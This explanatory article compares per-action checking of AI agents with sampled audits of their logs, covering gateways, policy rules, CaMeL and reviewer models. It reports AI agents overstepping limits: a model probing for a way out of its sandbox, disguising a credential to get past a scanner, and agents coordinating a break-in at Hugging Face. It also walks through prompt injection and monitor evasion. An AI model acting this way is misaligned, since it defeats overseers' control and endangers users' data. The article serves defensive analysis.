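# Verifying every action of AI agents versus auditing sampled evidence of their behaviour

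## What it means to verify an agent's actions or to audit a sample of them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, with little or no human direction between steps. The tools are ordinary software, such as file systems, mail clients, databases, payment services and command lines. Because they act on real systems, an agent's error can delete records or send money to the wrong account. Whoever is accountable for such errors can check every action as the agent takes it, or log the actions and examine a sample of the logs afterwards. The case for checking everything developed in computer security, while sampling comes from financial auditing, where it replaced an older ideal of checking everything. The two approaches are hard to compare because people use the word "verify" for at least four different operations.

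### One run, from instruction to last action

The model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A surrounding program picks the request out of the text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. An action, or tool call, is one request together with its result. A run is everything one agent does on one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

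Suppose an employee in a purchasing department asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract and mail her the summary. *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela's article for the security-training organisation SANS, uses a similar task. With plausible tool calls added, the run might go as follows.

| Action | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open file: the supplier's contract | The text of the contract |
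| 2 | Search files: earlier contracts with the same supplier | One match |
| 3 | Write file: a one-page summary | Saved |
| 4 | Send mail: to the employee, summary attached | Accepted for delivery |

The record of this run is the stored log, containing the employee's instruction, the four requests, the four results and, if the firm keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote between steps.

Besides its ordinary clauses, Valenzuela's contract contains text that the employee who asked for the summary can't see. The text instructs the agent to collect any passwords and access tokens available to it, post them to a web address and tell the user nothing. The agent complies. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In the table above, the attack would add one row, a web request carrying credentials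 to an outside address. The employee still gets a clean summary, so the two runs look the same to her.

### Recording, authorising, reviewing, confirming

Recording an action means storing what the agent requested and what came back. This doesn't prevent the action, and problems go unnoticed until somebody reads the record. Valenzuela remarks that the logs show nothing wrong after the attack on the contract agent, but that depends on what the firm logs. A list of logins would show nothing odd, while a record of every tool call would include the web request.

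Authorising happens before the tool runs. Typically, every call goes through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, which passes the call to a policy engine that uses written rules to decide whether to allow it. Rules for the contract agent might permit it to read the contracts folder, save files in a working folder and email colleagues. The policy engine would then block the web request, regardless of the hidden text's instructions. But it checks only whether a call is of a permitted kind, so it would allow an email to a colleague even if the summary in it got the termination clause backwards.

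To catch that error, someone has to review the run, which means judging whether the action was right given the task. The reviewer can be a person or a reviewer model, which is an AI model that reads an agent's actions or records and judges whether they are harmful. Either one has to compare the summary with the contract, which takes far more work than looking up a rule. Review can also happen before an action, as when a manager approves a payment before it goes out. It differs from authorisation mainly because the reviewer judges the particular call, given the run and its purpose, rather than checking whether that kind of call is allowed.

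The fourth operation, confirming, means checking whether the action had the effect it was supposed to have. An email that a mail server lists as "accepted for delivery" may still bounce, and a payment tool can report success for a transfer that the bank rejects the next morning. Confirming the effect therefore requires evidence from outside the agent's own record, such as a bank statement.

Each operation can reach all or part of an agent's activity, and its coverage is the share of runs or actions it reaches. A claim about coverage therefore means little unless it specifies the operation. Take a firm whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day, with about 8 actions in each. Ten of those runs, or 0.1%, are harmful, including one in which an agent leaks credentials and another in which an agent pays a forged invoice. The firm might record all 80,000 actions, authorise all 80,000 at a gateway,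 review 2% of runs and confirm only outgoing payments. Its managers could then truthfully tell the board both that they verify every action their agents take and that nobody has looked at 9,800 of the day's 10,000 runs.

A check can cover a harmful run and still fail to flag it, so the detection rate, which is the share of harmful runs that the check flags, matters as well as coverage. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs that it flags, also matters. Harmless runs are so common at this firm that even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra work. A reviewer model that reads every run and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 100 false alarms a day, ten times the number of harmful runs. Reviewing a random 2% of runs avoids most of that work, but the sample includes a harmful run only about once every five days on average.

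### The demand to check everything

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly put a barrier around the machine and cleared everyone inside to the highest level. It asked an expert panel for a research plan. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), started from a different threat, a malicious user who can write programs and whom a barrier would not stop because they already have legitimate access.

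The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user behind the program may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and their programs down the side, resources along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson required any mechanism that implements the idea to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson traced the concept to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

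Anderson showed that a Honeywell computer of the period failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs called on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, which broke the rule that the check must always apply. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was much too large to test completely.

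Instead of insisting on completeness, the Air Force could have relied on "tiger teams", which probed systems for weak spots by trying to break in. Anderson noted that every known team had succeeded so far, but he objected that a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown, since a flaw might lie where nobody had tried. Probing is a form of sampling, and Anderson did not think it could support a claim that a system was secure against an opponent who chooses where to attack.

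Saltzer and Schroeder gave the demand its best-known wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they called it complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. A gateway that checks an agent's first email and lets the next fifty through because the first one passed takes the same shortcut.

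For a long time, company networks had strong defences at the perimeter and gave broad access to anyone who had logged in. Zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, is a reaction against that design. Its principle is that no request should be trusted because of where it comes from or what the system allowed before. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as deciding access for each request, granting the least privilege needed, and treating the network as already compromised. A policy decision point makes each decision, and a policy enforcement point carries it out by opening or closing the connection. For an agent, the policy engine is part of the decision point and the gateway is the enforcement point.

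Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain the aim. Passengers pass through one checkpoint into the terminal, where everyone is treated as trusted. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, so the designer should move it closer to what needs protecting to shrink the trusted area.

NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" is less absolute than the slogan "never trust, always verify" suggests. It calls for continuous verification, with checks throughout the work and not only at login or at the end. But under one of its seven tenets, access holds for a session, and the evaluation behind it may have taken place only "sometime recently". How often to check again depends on balancing security against availability, usability and cost. Checking every tool call is stricter than zero trust as NIST describes it, so anyone who adopts that rule needs a justification other than the term "zero trust".

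### The audit that tests a selection

Auditors, like security engineers, began with the ideal of checking everything. Pixley's auditing textbook, published in England in 1881, told auditors to examine all of a company's transactions, and the tenth edition still did in 1910. In practice, Victorian accountants seem to have checked less, but they were reluctant to admit it because they were under criticism after several audit failures had ended in court. In the United States, auditors moved from "detailed" to "test" audits around the start of the twentieth century, apparently because the volume of detailed work had become enormous. British auditors kept checking entries against vouchers into the 1960s before they came to rely on samples and on the soundness of the client's own systems.

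The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, treats sampling as a fundamental tool. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* explains that auditors can rarely test 100% of a population, so they select part of it and draw a conclusion about the whole. The regulator adds that different approaches to sampling can lead to samples of very different size and make-up, so readers learn little from being told only that someone "sampled" the transactions.

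Cheap computing has weakened the practical reason for sampling, but some auditors resisted testing everything. When an article in the *Journal of Accountancy* praised software that could test all of a client's data, Chazen objected in a 1998 letter that full testing could raise expectations of an audit to an unacceptable level. He pointed out that the standard audit report promised an examination "on a test basis". His objection was partly meant to protect the profession from blame, but it also applies to agents. An auditor who tested a sample can explain that the bad transaction was not in it, but a firm that claims to review every agent run cannot use that explanation when it gets one wrong.

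Saltzer and Schroeder described a computer security version of the auditor's approach, which they called compromise recording, but they had reservations about it. Instead of preventing every breach, the system reliably records that a breach has happened. They compared this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, which the next person to use it will notice. The method works when finding out late is still useful. In their example, a military plan can be replaced once it is known that the enemy has seen it. The method works badly for a payment that nobody can reverse. They explained that computer systems rarely used it because a break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo other damage along with the stored records of it.

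### A correctly identified agent can still do the wrong thing

Most zero-trust systems in use check who is asking, from which device and from where. Valenzuela objects that a subverted agent can pass all of these checks. The contract agent has a valid identity and runs on the firm's own machine from its usual address, both before and after it reads the poisoned document.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on the shared supercomputers that research groups use, and calls it the hijacked authorised agent. Authentication keeps out agents without valid credentials, and authorisation keeps an agent from accessing what its user may not. Neither stops a hijacked agent, because it already has all of its user's rights. If the user works on three projects, an agent started for one of them can read the data of all three. It can then send that data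 out through the encrypted connection to its own model provider, a connection it needs to work. Li and colleagues call identity-centred zero trust necessary but insufficient here.

Threats from users with legitimate access are not new. Anderson's malicious user had such access, and Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared system is an intruder who is "an otherwise legitimate user". In the NIST guide, Rose and colleagues also list deviations from a requester's usual patterns among the things a policy may weigh. Agents mainly change how quickly a trustworthy requester can become untrustworthy. An employee's intentions seldom change between opening a document and closing it, but an agent's course of action can, because the agent may follow instructions in text it is reading as data. In the contract run, the cause of the harm arrives with the result of action 1, after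 any login check has finished.

Checking each individual call closes some of the gap. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) traces part of the problem to trust that is passed along without being checked. A client identifies itself to an agent platform, the platform calls a tool, and the client ends up relying on a tool it never checked. The paper proposes issuing a new, short-lived access token for each step, limited to one purpose, and checking on every call that the token has not expired or become invalid. An agent cannot pay an invoice with a token that only allows it to read contracts, but it can still read the wrong contract.

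Valenzuela goes further and compares each action with the task, as do Li and colleagues. Valenzuela treats the scope that a firm writes down when it first deploys an agent as a contract (this agent reads documents, drafts replies and returns summaries), and a gateway blocks whatever falls outside it. Li and colleagues use the task to set limits on which files, tools and network addresses an agent may use and on how much data it may use, and they monitor the agent against those limits while it runs. They argue that an attacker cannot use persuasion to get past such a limit, because it either permits an action or does not. That is true of actions outside the limits, but in a test on their own set of attacks the limits alone caught 75%, so some attacks evidently stayed within them. The system needed a second layer that matches known injection patterns to reach 100%.

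So even a gateway that checks every call against a well-written scope performs only one of the four operations, authorising. If one of the firm's ten harmful runs consists entirely of permitted calls, its record will show an approval at every step, and the firm will learn of the harm only if somebody reviews that run or confirms what it did.

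## What is missed when only part of an agent's tool use is inspected

Reviewers of agent runs usually see only part of what the agents did. They may read only some of the runs, or only some of the actions in each run. The record may omit parts of each action, such as its result. Reviewers may also monitor only one channel, such as calls through the gateway, and miss effects on other systems. Each of these gaps would hide something different in the purchasing department's contract run, where hidden text made the agent leak credentials.

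| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer misses |
|---|---|
| A random 2% of runs | The whole leak, if it happened in one of the other 98% |
| Only the emails in each run | The web request that carried the credentials |
| Requests without results | The hidden text, which arrived as the result of opening the contract |
| Calls through the gateway | Anything a tool does on its own after the gateway has let the call through |

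### Skipped actions, missing fields and unseen channels

Reviewing only some actions saves money. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested one way of doing this on recorded runs of office tasks. Cheap rules picked out risky-looking actions, and a reviewer model examined only those. When the model examined every action instead, it caught ten harmful runs that the selective version missed. In five of the ten, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm: an upgrade of a software library, a call in Python code that was not on the rules' keyword list, a final report, and two clicks in a browser. These are everyday actions, so rules that look for risky ones will tend to miss them. In the other five runs, the reviewer model saw the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run, which took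 one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious". Examining fewer actions gave the model fewer chances to reach three.

The two clicks were also a problem because the test data identified each click by a page element's number and left out the text on the button or link, so the rules could not tell "Cancel" from "Delete project". The reviewer model that examined every action flagged both runs at those clicks, presumably because it could also read what the agent had done and written beforehand.

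Injected instructions arrive in ordinary tool results, such as web pages and command logs. These results are tempting to drop or shorten because one may be an entire web page. Zhang and colleagues shortened them before passing them to their reviewer model. Someone who saw only the contract agent's requests would find the web request containing the credentials but could not tell whether the agent had followed the employee, a hidden instruction or neither.

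Inspecting only the agent's own record misses activity that appears only in other channels. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that uses a tool from an outside supplier. The tool does the legitimate work the user asked for, but code inside it also reads a file of credentials and sends it to an attacker. The agent's transcript contains one ordinary tool call. The theft appears only in the system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or sends data.

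King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions as both transcripts and system calls, and ran ten detectors on each kind of evidence. They scored a detector by the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For attacks that leak data by writing it to a log, the detectors averaged 0.586 on the transcript and 0.976 on the system calls. For attacks that manipulate the text an agent retrieves, they averaged 0.906 on the transcript and 0.703 on the system calls, because changing text leaves no distinctive trace in the operating system. Scores passed 0.75, the researchers' threshold for acceptable performance, on all twelve kinds of attack only when the detectors had both kinds of evidence. The detectors had already seen examples of each kind of attack, and the researchers had written the tampered tools themselves, so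 the scores are probably higher than a firm would get. The pattern of which evidence reveals which attack should be more reliable than the scores.

### The odds of seeing enough

How much a partial inspection misses depends on how many steps of a harm the reviewer needs to see. Suppose a harm takes k steps and the reviewer inspects each step with probability p, independently of the others. If the reviewer must see all k steps to recognise the harm, they catch it with probability pᵏ. If any one step is enough, they miss it only when they inspect none of the steps, so they catch it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and k = 4, these probabilities are about 6% and 94%.

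The table shows the chance of catching a four-step harm at different levels of coverage. The last column is for a reviewer who spends the same effort reading every action in a random share of runs and nothing in the rest. All the figures assume that a reviewer who has seen enough will recognise the harm.

| Share inspected | Single actions, all four needed | Single actions, any one enough | Whole runs |
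|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 99.99% | 90% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 34% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.00002% | 8% | 2% |

*SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a simple example of a harm that a reviewer can recognise only by seeing every step. Reading an internal document is safe and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may have leaked them. The paper calls it "safety drift" when each action in a run looks safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. If a firm sampled 2% of its agents' actions at random, a reviewer would see both steps of such a leak only once in 2,500 leaks. Sampling 2% of whole runs would raise that to once in 50, for about the same amount of reading.

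For many harms, the detection rate will fall between the results of the two formulas. If any two of the four steps are enough to reveal the harm, inspecting half of all actions catches 69% of cases, compared with 50% for inspecting half of all whole runs. But firms usually sample because they can't afford to inspect that much. At 2% coverage, inspecting single actions catches only 0.2% of these harms, while inspecting whole runs catches 2%.

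Whole runs are usually the better unit to sample, although single actions do better when any one of several steps is enough, by 94% to 50% in the example. If a step is clearly harmful on its own, a firm can often write a rule for it and apply the rule to every action, without sampling. If a step is only suspicious, the reviewer has to read what came before it. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewer model the task and the agent's recent records along with each selected action, so it was reading a good part of the run anyway.

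The formulas also assume that actions are selected for review at random. When they are selected by rules, p depends on the kind of action. If the rules send half of all actions to a reviewer but never a library upgrade, then p = 0 for library upgrades, however many an attack involves.

### OpenAI's switch to monitoring whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment so that it could post results to a public website, although it had been told to post them only on the company's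 internal chat.

In another case, the model tried to get hold of private solutions that other systems had submitted for the problem it was working on. A security scanner recognised a credential in the attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential and got past the scanner. OpenAI comments that in a case like this, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The model had also written, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner, so someone reading the run from the beginning could easily have seen what it was doing.

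OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before and that it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. It also notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same bad action in a replay, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environments were imperfect. OpenAI already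 knew what had gone wrong in the situations it chose, so the test doesn't measure how well the monitor would detect a new kind of failure. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that observation depends on the same safeguards working.

### Harm that no single run contains

Even a monitor that receives the whole run may use it poorly. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two were almost perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on the short ones did not predict the drop. A firm whose agents work for hours therefore has to test its reviewer model on runs of that length. Reading more of a run also can't help if the evidence lies outside it. In a condition where the harmful and harmless transcripts were statistically identical, the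 monitors' scores stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length.

Sometimes that evidence is in an earlier run. An agent may save a file in one session that causes harm when an agent opens it in a later session. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested such attacks on seven agent configurations. In 834 of 1,890 tests (44.1%), the agent completed the user's task and the attack also succeeded through its full chain of sessions. The user in these cases has finished work and no obvious reason to complain. If a reviewer has to read both sessions to see the harm, a random 2% sample of runs includes both only 0.04% of the time.

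An attacker can also divide the work among many user accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied this from the position of a company that offers agents to the public. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught nearly all the cyberattacks that stayed within a single transcript, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. The researchers then built a monitor that groups similar transcripts from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a reviewer model.

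The grouping helped somewhat. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of the divided attacks, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Brown and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, so the 55% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20%. They write that their method does not solve the problem. The method works only if the pieces of an attack resemble each other, so an attacker who disguises them well enough can still get through.

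The largest known case of harm spread across runs happened at OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, the company found evidence that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Each run had its own isolated environment without direct internet access, but the environments shared a service for downloading software packages. Agents used this service to leave messages for one another, and some exploited weaknesses in it to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

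The agents built on each other's work. One found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Agents in separate runs reproduced a break-in technique that another agent had worked out, and in one run an agent used a credential another agent had stolen. Someone reading only a late run would see an agent using a working credential and might not learn where it came from. OpenAI concludes that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

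Still, the incident differs from the divided attacks that Brown and colleagues studied, where each transcript looked harmless. Many of the runs at OpenAI contained obviously forbidden actions, so the second formula applies, with runs in place of actions. A random 2% sample would have included about 14 of the 700 attacking runs, and the chance of missing all of them is less than one in a million. A competent reviewer would have seen that something was badly wrong. But the reviewer could not have told from 14 runs that 700 agents were involved, and would have had to read them quickly, because the break-in lasted only from 11 to 13 July. To see the full extent, OpenAI needed records from the shared package service as well as from the runs. There had been earlier warnings, but the decisive investigation was prompted by an alert on 19 July from a tool that monitors the company's internal systems.

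In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber of the security vendor Teleport argues that actions each agent is authorised to take can be destructive in combination, so firms should limit what groups of agents may do. Webber leads marketing for a product that does this, but the incident does support his view that such limits are needed.

### When a single action is enough

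Inspecting single actions is still useful, because many harms are visible in one. If an agent deletes a customer database, anybody can recognise the damage from the command alone. In one of the misbehaviours that OpenAI's new safeguards missed in the replay test, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect, which may be why OpenAI rated the miss low in severity. A simple rule against that command would have caught it without any knowledge of the rest of the run.

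The agents in the Hugging Face incident were working without "auto-review", a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permissions before they run. OpenAI later tested auto-review on some of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it was testing its own product on an attack it already understood. But if the result holds, checking individual calls could have interrupted the coordinated attack without detecting the coordination, because the attack depended on individual agents taking dangerous steps.

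Payments are harder to judge than deletions. A transfer of €4,000 to a supplier looks the same whether the invoice is genuine or forged, so the reviewer has to check earlier steps to find out. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in a simulated security team of agents, where a phishing email tricks the agents into adding its sender to a list of trusted addresses. Most of the agents' actions are routine, and the edit to the list is the clearest sign of trouble, so it is a good point to inspect. But editing the list is also a normal part of the job, and the reviewer model could identify this edit as wrong only by tracing it back to the instructions in the email.

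## How to check each tool call before it runs

A gateway has to decide on each call during the run, usually with less information than a reviewer has afterwards. For example, a customer tells an online shop's AI agent that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent requests a €40 refund through the refund tool. Several steps must come before a sound decision on that request, and a few more must follow before anyone can rely on the decision.

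### One refund on its way through the gateway

The call is certain to reach the gateway only if the agent has no other route to the payment service. An agent with a command line that can read the payment password could skip the refund tool. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, observe that firms most often build their checks into the agent's own program. They call this the structurally weakest choice, because whatever breaks the agent can also break the check. Their company builds a separate gateway and they report no measured results, but Anderson required a tamper-proof reference monitor for the same reason.

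The gateway then establishes which agent is calling and for whom. A hijacked agent could give a false name in its request, so in Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform inspects the running program and issues it a credential that expires within minutes, and the connection itself proves the agent's identity. The gateway also needs the identity of the support employee the agent is acting for. If the agent logs in as her, every later log will show that she paid the refund herself. With both identities, the gateway can allow the call only if both the employee and the agent are permitted to make it.

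The gateway must next check the arguments, reading them exactly as the tool will. For a refund, it must know whether "40" means euros or cents. Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, are much harder to check because one command can take many forms. In an example from *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a command stores the word for "delete" in a variable and then calls the variable, so a filter looking for the word misses it. AgentTrust is an open-source checker that sits between an agent and its tools. Without running anything, it rewrites each command in up to nine ways that undo such disguises, then applies the most severe verdict that any version receives. On 630 test cases, about 95 of them disguised, it missed 6.4% of dangerous actions with this step and 15.7% without it.

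The policy engine can now allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens to a call that no rule covers. Oswal and Cadeddu's gateway refuses it and lists it for an administrator, who can then write a rule. AgentTrust allows it by default, though the operator can change this. If AgentTrust fails, it marks the call for review. Refusing every call while a gateway is broken is safer, but it stops every agent, as Oswal and Cadeddu concede. Their gateway also checks a stop switch on every call, so an administrator can halt an agent at its next action.

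If the answer is "allow", the gateway obtains a credential for this refund alone, valid for one order, one amount and perhaps a minute, like the single-purpose tokens that Red Hat proposes. The agent never holds a password that it could use for something else or pass to another agent. The events before the Hugging Face break-in show the risk of sharing broader credentials. OpenAI had given many test environments the same credential for its package service, which was all the agents needed to set up their message board. In late June, agents found a flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, but within days agents had broken out through a different flaw in the same service. Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do by permitted means, but they don't fix flaws in the service behind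 the gateway.

The tool then runs, and the gateway records the call, the decision, the version of the rule used to make it and the result. The gateway still has to confirm that the refund happened. If the payment service doesn't respond in time, the refund may still have gone through, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. The gateway can attach the same reference number to both attempts so that the payment service recognises the repeat, then use that number to look up the refund.

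### A refund rule and three calls

Written out in full, the shop's rule might look like this:

```
rule     support-refunds, version 3
tool     issue_refund(order, amount_eur)
caller   support agent, acting for a signed-in support employee
require  the order belongs to the customer in the open ticket
         amount_eur > 0
         amount_eur <= paid on this order - already refunded on it
allow    if amount_eur <= 100
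         and refunded_today + amount_eur <= 1000
ask      if amount_eur > 100 and amount_eur <= 500
         and refunded_today + amount_eur <= 1000
refuse   everything else
```

Here `refunded_today` is the total that all the shop's support agents have refunded since midnight. Three calls on one day would go as follows.

| Time | Call | Refunded earlier that day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | €40 on an order of €60 | €300 | Allow |
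| 14:20 | €180 on an order of €180 | €700 | Ask a supervisor, because the amount is over €100 |
| 16:45 | €90 on an order of €120 | €940 | Refuse, because the day's total would reach €1,030 |

Even a rule this simple has gaps. An agent can avoid the supervisor by splitting the €180 into two refunds of €90, both of which the rule allows. To prevent this, the shop would have to count earlier refunds on the same order towards the €100. Two agents can also exceed the limit together if each requests €50 at the same moment when the total stands at €940, because either call alone would bring the total to only €990. The gateway therefore has to add the amount to the total when it allows the call, and subtract it again if the refund fails.

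The total also has to cover the whole shop. As Oswal and Cadeddu point out, an agent may exist only for a single task, so with a limit of €1,000 per agent, the total would restart at zero with every ticket.

### Fixed rules, with and without memory

Comparing a few numbers takes almost no time. AgentTrust does something similar for general-purpose agents, with 170 rules that catch actions such as opening a password file or wiping a log. On 300 test cases, it took a median of 1.72 milliseconds per action, missed 5.4% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones. A list of 50 obvious patterns missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions, so a firm can't match this result with a quickly written list.

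Yang wrote both the rules and the tests, which probably inflates the figures. An early version with 22 rules gave the correct result in 44.3% of the 300 cases, and a version with 68 rules did so in 94.0%. When the larger set of 630 cases exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the case in the test. The results show how well the rules cover dangers Yang has thought of.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a harder situation. They built 102 coding tasks in which the command looked harmless but the script or program it started destroyed a file. With a different rule-based checker, which passed doubtful cases to a model, 69.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no checker.

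The daily refund limit needs memory of earlier calls, and other rules describe whole sequences of calls. AgentTrust has seven of these sequence rules, including one for reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it out. Switching them off made no difference to accuracy, but every test case was a single action, so nobody knows yet how much they help. They took about 1.5 of the 1.7 milliseconds. An attacker could evade them by using a sequence that nobody has listed.

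### CaMeL and limits on where data may flow

Many firms run agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, hidden instructions can still make the agent send sensitive data out in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls what may go into the message.

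*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check each tool call before it runs. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as web pages and extracts information from it. The program that carries out the plan labels every value with its origin and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule checks those labels. For example, it might require that a new password come from the user.

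In the contract run, the plan would be to open the contract, summarise it and mail the summary to the employee. Only the second model would read the hidden text. The text could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a web request to a plan that already existed. CaMeL can therefore stop the credential theft even if nobody recognises the attack, but it can't check whether the summary is accurate.

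CaMeL also blocks harmless actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. The address comes from text that other people wrote, so a rule against untrusted recipients blocks the message even if the address is right. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 office, banking and travel tasks that contained no attacks. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, and CaMeL completed only 49 as intended. In another 22, both systems allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user wanted. The planning model was small, so a stronger one would do better, but it wouldn't remove the blocks, because those come from the rules.

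### Reviewer models in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of its coding agent in which a reviewer model replaces the user's approval. Fixed rules first let through actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. The reviewer model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes the results because they can contain hostile instructions.

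The review has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on each action, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

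In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI's auto-review for Codex checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions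 that exceeded the user's wishes and 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories. The figure for injections fell to 90.2% when deletion and tampering were included, though OpenAI thinks many of these misses were too minor to deny.

These rates are more informative than OpenAI's retrospective test on the Hugging Face runs, for which OpenAI gave no figures. Even so, Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving bad actions, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. They add that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check actions.

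Outside tests have had mixed results. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With Codex's reviewer on, 5.83% of the attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access and no reviewer, though part of that drop may come from the sandbox. Against three Claude models, no attempts succeeded in auto mode and only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence about Anthropic's reviewer. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a news report on a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, reports a miss rate of 81%, partly because many risky changes were file edits that never reached the reviewer.

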